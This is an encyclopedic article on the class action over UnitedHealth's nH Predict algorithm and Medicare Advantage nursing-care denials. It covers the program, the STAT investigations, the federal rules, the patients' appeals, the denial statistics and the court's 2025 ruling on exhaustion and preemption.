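# Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group: the lawsuit over nH Predict and Medicare Advantage denials

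## Medicare Advantage, nH Predict and the reporting that led to the lawsuit

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* is a proposed class action in the federal district court in Minnesota over nH Predict, a computer program that estimates how long an older patient will stay in a nursing facility after leaving the hospital. The estates of two patients sued in November 2023, and more patients and families have joined since. They allege that UnitedHealth Group, its insurance arm UnitedHealthcare and its subsidiary naviHealth (together, UnitedHealth) used the program in place of doctors to cut off care. UnitedHealth replies that physicians, not the program, make every denial. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims and let the other two, which concern the members' insurance contracts, go ahead. As of September 2026 no court had decided whether the allegations are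 true.

### Why a shorter stay saves the insurer money

Medicare is the federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays for each patient's care directly. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a set monthly amount for each member, with higher payments for sicker members. Some members also pay a premium. The insurer must use this money to provide nearly everything that traditional Medicare covers. The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) puts enrollment at 30.8 million people, just over half of those eligible, and federal spending on the plans at $454 billion.

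The monthly payment stays the same if a member spends another week in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or therapy, so the insurer bears the cost of the extra week. Traditional Medicare typically allows up to 100 days in such a facility after a three-day hospital stay, according to Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT whose investigations preceded the suit. But the patient must still need daily skilled care that only a facility can practically provide, so someone who could manage with therapy at home no longer qualifies. A good deal of money therefore depends on a judgment about when a patient has recovered enough to no longer need that care.

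UnitedHealth would not tell Ross and Herman how much it saves through naviHealth, which manages this care for its plans. Using enrollment figures and average nursing costs, they estimated the savings at several hundred million dollars a year. In a 2022 paper, executives at Optum, the UnitedHealth division that bought naviHealth, reported average savings of more than 20% per episode of care. Nursing homes had profited for decades from keeping patients as long as possible, and most patients would rather be at home, where the risk of infection is lower, so savings on that scale do not show that patients lost care they needed.

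### One patient's path through the appeals

Ross and Herman traced the case of Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare member in Wisconsin who is not a plaintiff, from the nursing home to a judge's ruling. She broke her leg in the summer of 2020, had surgery, and entered a nursing home on August 3. Her doctor had ordered her to stay off the leg for at least six weeks. The insurer's algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days, until about August 18. A couple of days after that date, at 4 p.m. on a Friday, she and her daughter learned that payment had stopped, although staff were still moving her with a hoist.

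A Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage tells the patient the date on which coverage will end. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, regulates what the notice must contain. The patient receives a detailed explanation only if they appeal. A patient who stays past the end date risks having to pay the bill unless the appeal succeeds.

The first appeal goes to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that reviews the case quickly. At this stage the insurer must prove that ending coverage is correct. A patient who loses can ask the same organization to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative law judge, and then to the Medicare Appeals Council. The plaintiffs count five stages because they include the original claim to the insurer, and UnitedHealth Group admits their list in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*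 (2026). In its 2025 ruling, the court counted four, starting from the first appeal.

Millam lost twice before her case reached a judge. Livanta, a Quality Improvement Organization, found no medical issues that required daily skilled nursing. She stayed in the nursing home anyway and owed almost $40,000 when she went home in late October. A few days later, the judge heard her appeal by video. He or she ruled on November 25 that the insurer had given no good reason to deny care to a patient who was still "a safety risk", and that her treatment should be paid for in full. Millam therefore didn't need to go to the Appeals Council. The ruling came about three months after the notice, and she had been able to wait that long only by going into debt.

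### How nH Predict works

The program existed before UnitedHealth owned it. Tom Scully, who had run Medicare under President George W. Bush, bought a small analytics firm called SeniorMetrix for $6 million because, as he later said on a podcast, "They had an algorithm." He renamed the firm naviHealth and offered to manage the care of Medicare Advantage insurers' members for the first 60 to 90 days after a hospital stay, with naviHealth and the insurers sharing the savings. Cardinal Health bought the company for $410 million in 2015, and the private equity firm Clayton, Dubilier & Rice paid $1.3 billion to take it over in 2018. UnitedHealth Group bought it in May 2020 for $2.5 billion, a figure the plaintiffs allege and UnitedHealth Group admits in its answer. The business took the name Home and Community Care in 2024.

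To get a prediction, a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist employed by naviHealth, enters the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age, living situation and physical abilities. In one session that Ross and Herman described, the coordinator answered prompts about a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes. The prompts covered how much trouble he had eating with a spoon, whether he could read and understand a newspaper, and how much help he needed to reach the toilet. The program uses such answers to search a database of about six million earlier patients for similar ones. Within minutes, it estimated that this man would stay 17 days.

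Length of stay is one of several nH Predict outputs. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed that February, also lists the expected physical gains, the intensity of therapy, the help the patient will need at discharge, the chance of a return to hospital, and where similar patients went. Former employees told Ross and Herman that naviHealth ran the program while the patient was in hospital and again on arrival at the nursing facility. Several of them found it useful but objected to how managers used the discharge date.

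A prediction like nH Predict's estimates how long similar patients stayed, which can differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that some people leave a nursing home because their money or insurance has run out. A database of past stays includes these people as well as those who left because they had recovered. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician, pointed out that a patient's condition can change suddenly, and nobody can know at admission what will happen later. An estimate that is right on average will be too short for many of the sicker patients, who will lose coverage early if the insurer treats it as a deadline.

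It is hard to judge from outside how good the estimates are. In 2023 naviHealth said that it had built the database over many years from providers' reports, and that the database covers other Medicare Advantage members. It would not give the exact sources, and it could not point to any peer-reviewed study comparing predicted discharge dates with patients' actual outcomes. The litigation has not yet resolved the question. In its answer, UnitedHealth Group denies outright the paragraph in which the plaintiffs describe the inputs, the six million records and the outputs. The same paragraph alleges that the program determines when payment stops and recommends denials, and UnitedHealth does not distinguish its objections to how the plaintiffs say the program works from its objections to how they say it is used.

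The parties also disagree about who sees the results. UnitedHealth Group says the program informs nursing facilities, care coordinators, members, families and caregivers. The plaintiffs allege that the reports rarely, if ever, reach patients or their doctors, and that employees refuse requests for them, saying they are proprietary. Both may be partly right, because naviHealth told Ross and Herman that it routinely shared the findings, "if not the report itself" in their paraphrase. A family could be told a discharge date without seeing how the program arrived at it.

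UnitedHealth says the care coordinator then uses the estimate to help choose a date for reviewing whether the stay is still medically necessary, but sets the schedule using their own clinical judgment. On that date, the coordinator collects records from the facility and either approves more days or passes the case to a medical director, who is a physician. Coordinators may not deny care. According to the company, the medical director decides by applying Medicare's criteria to the individual patient, without relying on nH Predict. About 1,500 coordinators work on continuing stays, and naviHealth has about 122 medical directors for all its reviews.

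So UnitedHealth accepts that the prediction can influence when a patient's coverage comes up for review, but disputes that it also influences the decision.

UnitedHealth Group also says that naviHealth first used nH Predict for UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage members on July 1, 2019, ten months before the purchase, and has never used it to decide coverage in rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, which leaves skilled nursing facilities. It says coordinators have not used the program since May 2023 in prior authorization, the approval an insurer gives before care begins. That statement implies that they used it earlier, and the date roughly matches the account of a current employee, who told Ross and Herman that the practice ended in the summer of 2023. UnitedHealth maintains that no medical director ever relied on the program to refuse a prior authorization.

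### The STAT investigations and the 1% target

The first STAT story, published on March 13, 2023, drew on federal records, court filings, confidential corporate documents and interviews with doctors, executives, lawyers and families. It opened with Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm predicted that she could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6-day estimate in concluding that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. This counts against the claim that physicians decide without the program. But Walter's insurer was Security Health Plan, and it denied her coverage in June 2019, before naviHealth worked for UnitedHealthcare. Her case shows that a reviewer could rely on the estimate, but not how often reviewers did so for the members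 in this lawsuit.

A July story, based on internal messages and interviews with five former employees, described coordinators protesting in 2021 that physician reviewers had ended payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. One supervisor conceded that a reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." A naviHealth manager told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trains reviewers to read the whole file.

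The November 14, 2023 story reported the performance target that has become central to the public case against UnitedHealth. Internal documents showed that in 2022 naviHealth expected its case managers (called care coordinators in UnitedHealth's filing) to keep nursing stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. For 2023, naviHealth cut the margin to less than 1%. The target applied to a whole caseload, so if the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, a 1% margin would allow them 101 days in total.

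That is less rigid than a limit on each patient, since one person's early departure could offset another's longer stay, but it is still very tight. The case manager in the session described above had 27 patients. If each had received an estimate of 17 days, the projected total would have been 459 days, and a 1% margin would have left fewer than five spare days for the whole list, which a single case of pneumonia could use up.

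UnitedHealth did not deny to Ross and Herman that the target existed. A spokesperson said it drew on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and was never applied to an individual patient's care. Three former case managers gave a different account. Amber Lynch, the only one who let the reporters use her name, said that supervisors held her to the number and that naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing her goals, including the length-of-stay target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines. The documents are stronger evidence than the recollections of three people from a staff of many hundreds, and they show that naviHealth rewarded agreement with the algorithm. They do not include a case in which a medical director refused care to meet the target. Case managers could not issue denials, so pressure on them would have had to affect care indirectly, through the extensions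 they did not request and the files they chose to send up for review.

The lawsuit followed that same month. The plaintiffs' account of the program relies heavily on STAT's reporting. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* cites STAT for the six million records, the 1% target and the disciplining of staff, so it adds no independent evidence on these points. The plaintiffs now have to confirm them from UnitedHealth's own files.

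### What federal rules require

Federal regulations limit how far an insurer may rely on a prediction. Under 42 CFR 422.101 (eCFR, *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*), a Medicare Advantage insurer must decide whether care is medically necessary using Medicare's coverage criteria and the patient's medical history, physician's recommendations and clinical notes. Another rule, 42 CFR 422.566, requires a physician or another suitable health professional to review a medical-necessity denial before the insurer issues it. According to FindLaw's *Organization determinations*, the reviewer must hold a current license and know Medicare's criteria.

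CMS adopted the current wording on medical necessity in April 2023, for coverage beginning January 1, 2024. The denials in the lawsuit run from 2022 to March 2024, so many came before that wording took effect. But the principle is older. In 1987, a federal judge held in *Fox v. Bowen* that nursing home patients have a right to an individual assessment of their need for therapy, and that blanket rules cannot replace it.

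CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) applied the rule to software. Insurers may use an algorithm to help estimate how long a patient will stay, but they may not end post-acute care (nursing, therapy and rehabilitation after a hospital stay) based on that estimate alone. Before the termination notice goes out, someone must re-assess the patient and find that the patient no longer needs that level of care. The procedure UnitedHealth describes, in which a physician individually reviews each case after the algorithm predicts a date, would satisfy this guidance unless the physician merely approved the predicted date.

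These requirements have stayed in place through three years of rulemaking. In April 2025 CMS declined to adopt extra guardrails it had proposed on insurers' use of AI, the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reported. It still intends to explore further rules on AI, according to AAMC, the association of US medical schools. The April 2025 rule also spelled out more fully which insurer decisions a patient can appeal, which the American Hospital Association (2025) described as closing loopholes. The next annual rule, which took effect in June 2026, dealt mainly with quality ratings and enrollment, and Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rule* (2026) called its agenda broadly deregulatory. The medical-necessity rule was still in the federal code in July 2026. In November 2026 CMS proposed another large package, and *CMS proposes Medicare Advantage food and coverage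 changes* (2026) gives separate timelines for its provisions in 2028, 2029 and 2030.

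## What the plaintiffs allege, how UnitedHealth answers, and what the numbers show

The estates of Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff filed the first complaint on November 14, 2023, the day STAT reported the 1% target. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss the Class Action Complaint* (2023) asked the court to throw the case out, and the plaintiffs then rewrote their complaint. The amended complaint of April 5, 2024 has seven claims and eight plaintiffs, who include Lokken's estate but not Tetzloff's.

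### The alleged scheme

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* alleges that nH Predict produces a discharge date and that UnitedHealth stops paying at about that time, whatever the patient's own doctor advises. It also alleges that managers discipline or fire employees who depart from the date. If a patient appeals and wins, the plaintiffs say, employees have instructions to issue a new denial immediately, so the patient has to start again. They say most patients eventually give up and either pay for the care themselves or go without. When a patient reaches an administrative law judge, according to the plaintiffs, UnitedHealth usually defaults or agrees to pay, which would keep cases away from the Medicare Appeals Council, the last step before court.

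The plaintiffs cite no document for the alleged instruction to issue new denials. They rely on what happened to several of the patients.

The first of the seven claims is breach of contract. The plaintiffs base it on a sentence they say is in every member's plan, which states that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you ..." according to whether the care is appropriate and covered. The sentence does not promise that a physician will make every decision or that nobody will consult software. To win on this sentence, the plaintiffs will probably have to show that the prediction in effect made the decision, not just that someone looked at it. In its answer, UnitedHealth Group neither confirms nor disputes the quotation, saying only that the plan documents "speak for themselves."

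The second claim is for breach of the duty of good faith that the law adds to contracts. The other five are unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith under the laws of 21 states, and violations of Oregon, Minnesota and California law. All seven depend on the accusation that UnitedHealth let a program replace individual review.

### Gene Lokken and Jackie Martin

Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fell at home around May 5, 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. His health was failing, and on May 11 he entered a nursing home as a hospice resident. After a month without physical activity he began to improve, and on June 24 an orthopedic doctor removed his splint and cleared him for physical therapy. UnitedHealth paid for his care from July 1 to July 20. It then stopped paying, saying that more days in the facility were not medically necessary.

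Notes from Lokken's therapist recorded weakness and reduced mobility, and the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth did not review them before deciding. His first appeal failed around August 1. The rejection letter said he had no acute medical issues, could feed himself and needed little help with washing and grooming. Later appeals failed too. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month, roughly $150,000 in all, until he died in the facility on July 17, 2023.

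UnitedHealth Group admits the dates of coverage but denies that it ignored the records. It says it doesn't know enough to confirm what the family paid. Even if the denial was wrong, UnitedHealth may not have owed the whole sum. If Lokken's plan followed traditional Medicare's usual limit of 100 days, it would have covered at most about 80 more days, which would have cost around $35,000 at those prices.

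Jackie Martin's case is the plaintiffs' clearest example of repeated denials. He broke his back in a fall in Tennessee and entered a nursing facility on April 21, 2023. On May 2, UnitedHealth gave notice that coverage would end two days later. He appealed to KePRO, the Quality Improvement Organization for his case, and won. On May 8, his son joined a conference call to explain how much care he still needed, and naviHealth staff allegedly replied that the notices would keep coming every week. The next came on May 10, and KePRO reversed that too. When a third came on May 16, Martin did not appeal. He went home on May 19 and died on May 23.

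The plaintiffs blame the denials for his death but do not state the cause of death. UnitedHealth Group denies the connection. It admits that the call took place but denies the rest of the plaintiffs' account of it.

Repeated notices can be legitimate. UnitedHealth Group points out in its *Defendants’ Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that insurers must keep reassessing patients, and that someone who needs a nursing facility on day 20 may not need it on day 30. In Martin's case, though, the second notice came only six days after KePRO's first decision. Whether it was justified depends on what, if anything, a reviewer found had changed since then.

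Glennette Kell's second denial is harder to explain as a reassessment. UnitedHealth issued it on September 26, 2023, the day before KePRO ruled in her favor on the first denial, so whoever wrote it could not have considered KePRO's reasons. But two weeks later KePRO concluded that she no longer needed skilled nursing care.

### The other patients' appeals

The table covers the remaining six patients. It follows the complaint, except that it uses UnitedHealth's corrected dates and results for Frank Perry's May 2023 notices. "Admission" means UnitedHealth refused to approve care before it began. In the other cases, UnitedHealth ended coverage of care already under way.

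| Patient | Date of denial | Setting | Result of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glennette Kell | September 14, 2023 | Nursing facility | Won |
| Glennette Kell | September 26 and October 5, 2023 | Nursing facility | Lost twice |
| Darlene Buckner | November 2023 (admission) | Nursing facility or rehabilitation hospital | Won, for nursing care |
| Darlene Buckner | December 7, 2023 | Hospital | No appeal alleged |
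| Carol Clemens | December 28, 2023 | Nursing facility | Lost |
| Carol Clemens | February 13, 2024 | Nursing facility | Lost twice |
| Frank Perry | Spring 2023 | Rehabilitation hospital | No appeal alleged |
| Frank Perry | May 10, 2023 | Nursing facility | Won |
| Frank Perry | May 15, 2023 | Nursing facility | Lost twice |
| Frank Perry | Fall 2023 (admission) | Rehabilitation hospital | UnitedHealth relented after his wife, a physician, called |
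| Frank Perry | Fall 2023 | Rehabilitation hospital | Lost |
| Frank Perry | December 2023 | Nursing facility | Lost |
| Frank Perry | February 2024 | Nursing facility | Won |
| Frank Perry | March 1, 2024 | Nursing facility | Won |
| Frank Perry | March 5, 2024 | Nursing facility | No appeal alleged |
| Carolyn Williams | March 2023 | Nursing facility | Won |
| Carolyn Williams | Soon afterwards | Nursing facility | No appeal alleged |
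| Carolyn Williams | May 2023 | Nursing facility | Lost |
| William Hull | July 24, 2023 (admission) | Nursing facility | No appeal alleged |

Including Lokken and Martin, the patients won eight first appeals and lost eight. None won at the second level. Their lawyers selected these eight patients, so they are not a representative sample, but their success rate is well below the 90% reversal rate that the same complaint alleges.

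The plaintiffs say that Clemens went home in January 2024 unable to walk without help, fell three days later and then had a brain bleed. They say Hull had a major stroke four days after UnitedHealth refused to pay for a nursing facility, and they argue that nurses would probably have recognized the early symptoms. By their account, Perry stayed on after a UnitedHealth representative told his wife that the last denial was a mistake, but naviHealth refused to accept that it was, and he faced a bill of $26,000. UnitedHealth denies the account of that call.

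Perry's three rehabilitation hospital denials and Buckner's hospital stay fall outside the area where UnitedHealth says it used nH Predict. The hospital stay may account for much of the $67,000 Buckner says she owes. UnitedHealth also says its coordinators stopped using the program for admissions in May 2023, before it turned down Hull and Buckner. If that is right, nH Predict played no part in any of the denials those two describe. UnitedHealth cut short at least one nursing facility stay for each of the other six patients, and it acknowledges using the program for such stays.

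Even for those six, the complaint gives no predicted discharge date. UnitedHealth's alleged refusal to release the reports would explain why. But without the dates, readers of the complaint can't tell whether payment stopped on the predicted date, as STAT showed it did for Frances Walter.

### UnitedHealth's account of who decides

A defendant in a US civil case must respond to each paragraph of the complaint by admitting it, denying it or saying it lacks the knowledge to do either. UnitedHealth denies the central paragraphs outright, including those on the 1% target and the instruction to issue new denials. But the paragraph on the target also accuses the company of deliberately restricting its employees' discretion, so UnitedHealth could deny it without disputing that a target existed.

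In a footnote to its 2024 reply brief, UnitedHealth denies that artificial intelligence determines whether members receive nursing care and says that physicians decide.

In the February 2025 ruling, Judge Tunheim wrote that UnitedHealth Group "denies any use of nH Predict," but the company's brief didn't go that far. In the footnote, the company disputed what the program decides, not whether anyone uses it. Elsewhere in the brief, it argued that Medicare officials should first consider "whether the use of nH Predict complied with CMS regulations." That phrase could simply describe the plaintiffs' claim, but the company acknowledged the use of nH Predict in its February 2026 filing.

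Kell says that after each denial she asked for the name of the doctor who had made the decision, and that UnitedHealth would not tell her. The company answers that it lacks the knowledge to confirm or deny this. If a physician reviewed each case, UnitedHealth's files should contain the physician's name and some record of what the physician read.

### Where the 90%, 80% and 0.2% figures come from

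The most widely repeated allegation in the case is that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" and that UnitedHealth knows it. The figure is a reversal rate, based on the plaintiffs' allegation that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal, either within the company or by an administrative law judge. They plead this "upon information and belief", which means they believe it but cannot yet prove it, and they cite no source. UnitedHealth denies the allegation.

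The wording also leaves out the Quality Improvement Organizations, which rejected many of the plaintiffs' own appeals. If UnitedHealth usually concedes appeals that reach a judge, as the plaintiffs allege, reversals at that stage may reflect its legal tactics as much as the quality of the original decisions.

The complaint's second figure, that more than 80% of appealed prior authorization denials are overturned, comes from a better source, Senator Richard Blumenthal's statement at a Senate hearing in May 2023. It also matches industry data. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, found a rate above 80% in every year from 2019 to 2024. UnitedHealth denies that the figure is true of its own decisions. Most of the lawsuit is about care that UnitedHealth cut short, not prior authorization.

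The third figure comes from the wrong market. The plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, citing an earlier KFF study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which mainly serve people too young for Medicare. KFF found that patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of prior authorization denials in Medicare Advantage in 2024. That rate is more than fifty times as high, though most denials still go unchallenged.

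The reversal rate is a poor measure of how many denials were wrong, because so few patients appeal. In KFF's 2024 data, patients appealed 11.5% of denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. Out of every 1,000 denials, that means about 93 were reversed, 22 were upheld, and 885 were never appealed. The share of wrong denials could therefore be anywhere from about 9%, if all 885 were correct, to about 98%, if all 885 were wrong.

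The true figure could lie almost anywhere in between, because the people who appeal may differ from those who don't. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the denials that nobody appealed would be correct more often than the ones that were appealed. But someone recovering from a stroke may be too ill to challenge even an obvious mistake. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the reviewer made a mistake, because, as KFF notes, the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later.

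The reversal rate may have fallen since then. *Where prior authorization stands* (Becker's Payer Issues, 2026) reports that KFF's August 2026 analysis of 2025 data found that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of requests and reversed 67% of the denials that patients appealed. If patients again appealed 11.5% of denials, insurers would have reversed 77 of every 1,000 denials and upheld 38 on appeal. The newer numbers come from reports that insurers must now publish, so the different source may explain part of the change.

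A better way to estimate errors is to re-examine a sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services did this for requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019. The review found that 13% should have been approved, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). That rate is worrying, equivalent to almost 85,000 requests over the year, but it is far below 80%.

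None of these figures is an error rate for nH Predict. To calculate one, researchers would have to compare the program's predictions with the care patients turned out to need, including patients who never received a denial.

### UnitedHealthcare's rising denial rates

The Senate subcommittee's report, which its Democratic majority staff published on October 17, 2024, is the most detailed public record of how UnitedHealthcare's denials changed while naviHealth was taking over its post-acute care. The staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together cover nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members. They also obtained prior authorization denial rates for post-acute care alone, which insurers do not normally publish.

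UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of these requests in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6% over the same period. For skilled nursing facilities, the rate rose ninefold, from 1.4% to 12.6%. The staff found no sign that members had become healthier in a way that would explain the increase.

The timing fits the plaintiffs' account in one respect. In March 2021 UnitedHealthcare announced internally that it was moving post-acute care for Medicare Advantage members to naviHealth, and 2022 was the first full year of that arrangement. A company presentation from January 2022 describes a naviHealth coordinator completing nH Predict while the patient is still in hospital "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement". UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document is mistaken if it suggests the program determined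 admissions. The presentation could still accurately describe how coordinators used the program, since it predates May 2023, when the company says they stopped using it for admissions.

But UnitedHealth says nH Predict had been in use since July 2019, well before the steepest increases. In 2021, naviHealth took over management, bringing its own staff and procedures as well as its software. The change of management could therefore explain the rise at least as well as nH Predict could.

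In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare also tested a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to human reviewers. According to committee minutes, testing led to faster reviews and more denials. The minutes attribute the extra denials to evidence against the requests that the original reviewers had missed. In April the committee approved a separate tool that pointed clinicians to relevant passages in the records and cut six to ten minutes from each review. Either tool could have raised the denial rate without nH Predict.

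The subcommittee did not claim to have separated these causes, but its staff called the data troubling whether the denials came from software or human judgment. A UnitedHealthcare spokesperson, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans 'intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits'*, said the report mischaracterized the company's practices and ignored federal criteria "demanding greater scrutiny around post-acute care."

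The documents are more useful to the plaintiffs as evidence of what UnitedHealth knew. An email summarizing a January 2023 meeting says that in post-acute care "we've experienced a high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates." It gives no percentage, but it shows that staff knew about frequent reversals ten months before the lawsuit. They discussed collecting better information at the start, which would help any patient whose request was incomplete. They also discussed using machine learning to flag the cases most likely to end in an appeal, which could direct attention toward patients likely to appeal and away from those who would accept a wrong denial.

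More recent federal data are worse for naviHealth. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a review by the HHS inspector general's office, examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. naviHealth, which also works for other insurers, handled half of the requests. It denied 14% of them, while insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11% and other contractors denied 9%. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

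That is higher than the plaintiffs' 90%, but it comes from a year after UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admissions. If the company is right about the date, the program cannot have caused those denials, and the fault lies elsewhere in naviHealth's reviews. This would weaken the case against the software, but it would also suggest that the human review that federal rules require is a poor safeguard.

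## The February 2025 ruling: why two contract claims survived

In its motion to dismiss of May 20, 2024, UnitedHealth made two arguments, either of which could have ended the case without a decision on whether the allegations were true. The first was that none of the patients had finished the Medicare appeals process, which the law normally requires before a lawsuit (the exhaustion rule). The second was that all seven claims relied on state law, which UnitedHealth said the federal Medicare Act displaces for Medicare Advantage plans (preemption).

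On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim. UnitedHealth had to argue on the same assumption, so the ruling describes a scheme that the plaintiffs had alleged but not yet proved.

### The arguments in 2024

UnitedHealth had also made both arguments against the original complaint. In its *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (February 2024), the company said no court could judge these denials without applying Medicare's own rules. At a hearing on August 29, its lawyer Nicholas Pappas said federal regulations already require a physician or similar professional to review a denial, so using AI in place of physicians would be "already illegal under the Medicare regulations." On this view, state law added nothing. Pappas relied mainly on *Do Sung Uhm v. Humana* (2010),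 in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the Medicare Act preempted a member's state-law claims.

The plaintiffs replied that they were challenging how UnitedHealth makes decisions, not asking for benefits. Their lawyer David Asp told the judge that even if they won, UnitedHealth could reconsider the same requests and deny them again for a different reason. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2024) adds that the officials who hear Medicare appeals can restore a patient's coverage but cannot order an insurer to stop using a program. The plaintiffs also argued that the Eighth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal judges in Minnesota, views preemption more narrowly than the Ninth Circuit does.

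Judge Tunheim asked few questions, but two concerned central issues in the case. According to the transcript, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Motions Hearing* (2024), he asked where the AI claim came from, since he understood the defense to say that a doctor still decides. "This isn't farmed out to AI, is it?" he said. Asp answered that this was exactly the allegation, and that UnitedHealth punishes medical directors who don't follow the program. The judge also asked Pappas, "Do the terms of the insurance contract matter?" Pappas said they mattered only because they confirmed that Medicare's regulations apply, but the ruling gave the contract much more weight.

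### Why the judge excused the unfinished appeals

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), dated February 13, begins with the exhaustion requirement, which covers any claim that "arises under" the Medicare Act. In *Heckler v. Ringer* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this includes claims under other laws if they are "inextricably intertwined" with a decision about benefits. Judge Tunheim put all seven claims in that category. He reasoned that although the plaintiffs might object to the process, they were in court because UnitedHealth had denied them coverage.

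They therefore had to meet the rule's two requirements. A patient must have presented a claim for benefits and pursued it to a final decision. Courts can sometimes excuse the second requirement, but never the first. The judge found that all the plaintiffs had presented claims, because UnitedHealth could only have denied claims that had been submitted. But none had obtained a final decision from the Medicare Appeals Council.

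UnitedHealth argued that the court could excuse unfinished appeals only for constitutional claims. The plaintiffs replied that some courts do not treat private Medicare insurers as part of the government for constitutional purposes, so under UnitedHealth's rule those insurers' members might never qualify for an exception. The judge rejected the restriction in a footnote and turned to the factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a Supreme Court case about disability benefits. Those factors are whether the claim is collateral to (separate from) the claim for benefits, whether waiting would cause irreparable harm, and whether finishing the appeals would be futile.

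The plaintiffs lost on the first factor. Judge Tunheim found it "difficult to conceive of a situation" in which a claim could arise under the Medicare Act and also be wholly collateral to a claim for benefits. The plaintiffs had cited *Schoolcraft v. Sullivan* (1992), in which the Eighth Circuit treated a challenge to the procedures for reviewing disability claims as collateral. He did not apply that case because the appeals court had not first asked whether the claims arose under the benefits statute.

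This step in the ruling is awkward because only claims that arise under the Act need an exception, and if such claims can hardly ever be collateral, a court that required all three factors would almost never grant one. The judge avoided that result by relying on *Bowen v. City of New York* (1986), in which the Supreme Court warned against applying the factors mechanically. He also noted that the Eighth Circuit has not settled whether a plaintiff needs all three, since it joined them with "and" in one decision and "or" in another. An appeals court that required all three would have to reject his view of what counts as collateral or reverse his decision to grant the exception.

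UnitedHealth argued that delayed payment is not irreparable harm because the money can still be paid later. Judge Tunheim had found no irreparable harm in an earlier case, but there benefits continued during the appeal. Nursing patients must pay for care themselves or go without it once coverage stops. As examples of harm that later payment could not repair, the plaintiffs' brief cited Carolyn Williams, who died five days after a denial, and Gene Lokken, whose appeal was still open almost a year after his death.

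The finding of futility depends on two allegations: that UnitedHealth issues a new denial whenever a patient wins, and that it pays the few claims that get close to the end of the process. If both are true, hardly any case could reach a court. UnitedHealth gave an example of the second in its February 2024 memorandum. It said an administrative law judge had ruled for Dale Tetzloff, one of the two original patients, in a decision both sides agreed to, and that his claim was therefore moot, leaving nothing for a court to decide. His case shows how an agreement to pay can keep a dispute out of court, though one case does not establish a practice.

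The allegation of repeated denials doesn't help every plaintiff. Half of the first appeals described in the complaint failed, and someone who loses can continue to the next stage without facing a new denial. UnitedHealth told the judge that Lokken and another plaintiff were still pursuing their appeals. For them, the futility argument depends mostly on the claim that UnitedHealth pays before the last step. Because the judge treated exhaustion as a question of the court's jurisdiction, UnitedHealth may be able to raise exhaustion again with evidence about how these appeals usually end.

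### How federal law displaced five claims

Under the Medicare Advantage preemption clause, federal standards "shall supersede any State law or regulation" with respect to the plans. The clause exempts only state licensing and solvency laws. Until 2003, it displaced state rules only if they were inconsistent with federal ones. Congress removed that condition, so federal standards can now displace a state rule even if an insurer could easily obey both.

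The plaintiffs argued that the clause covers only statutes and regulations. That reading would have saved their common-law claims, since common law, which includes most contract law, consists of rules that courts make through their decisions. The plaintiffs relied on *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), in which the Supreme Court considered a boat safety statute that displaced "a law or regulation" of a state. The Court held that the phrase did not reach common-law claims. It reasoned that if "law" were broad enough to include judge-made rules, it would also include regulations, and Congress would have had no reason to mention regulations separately.

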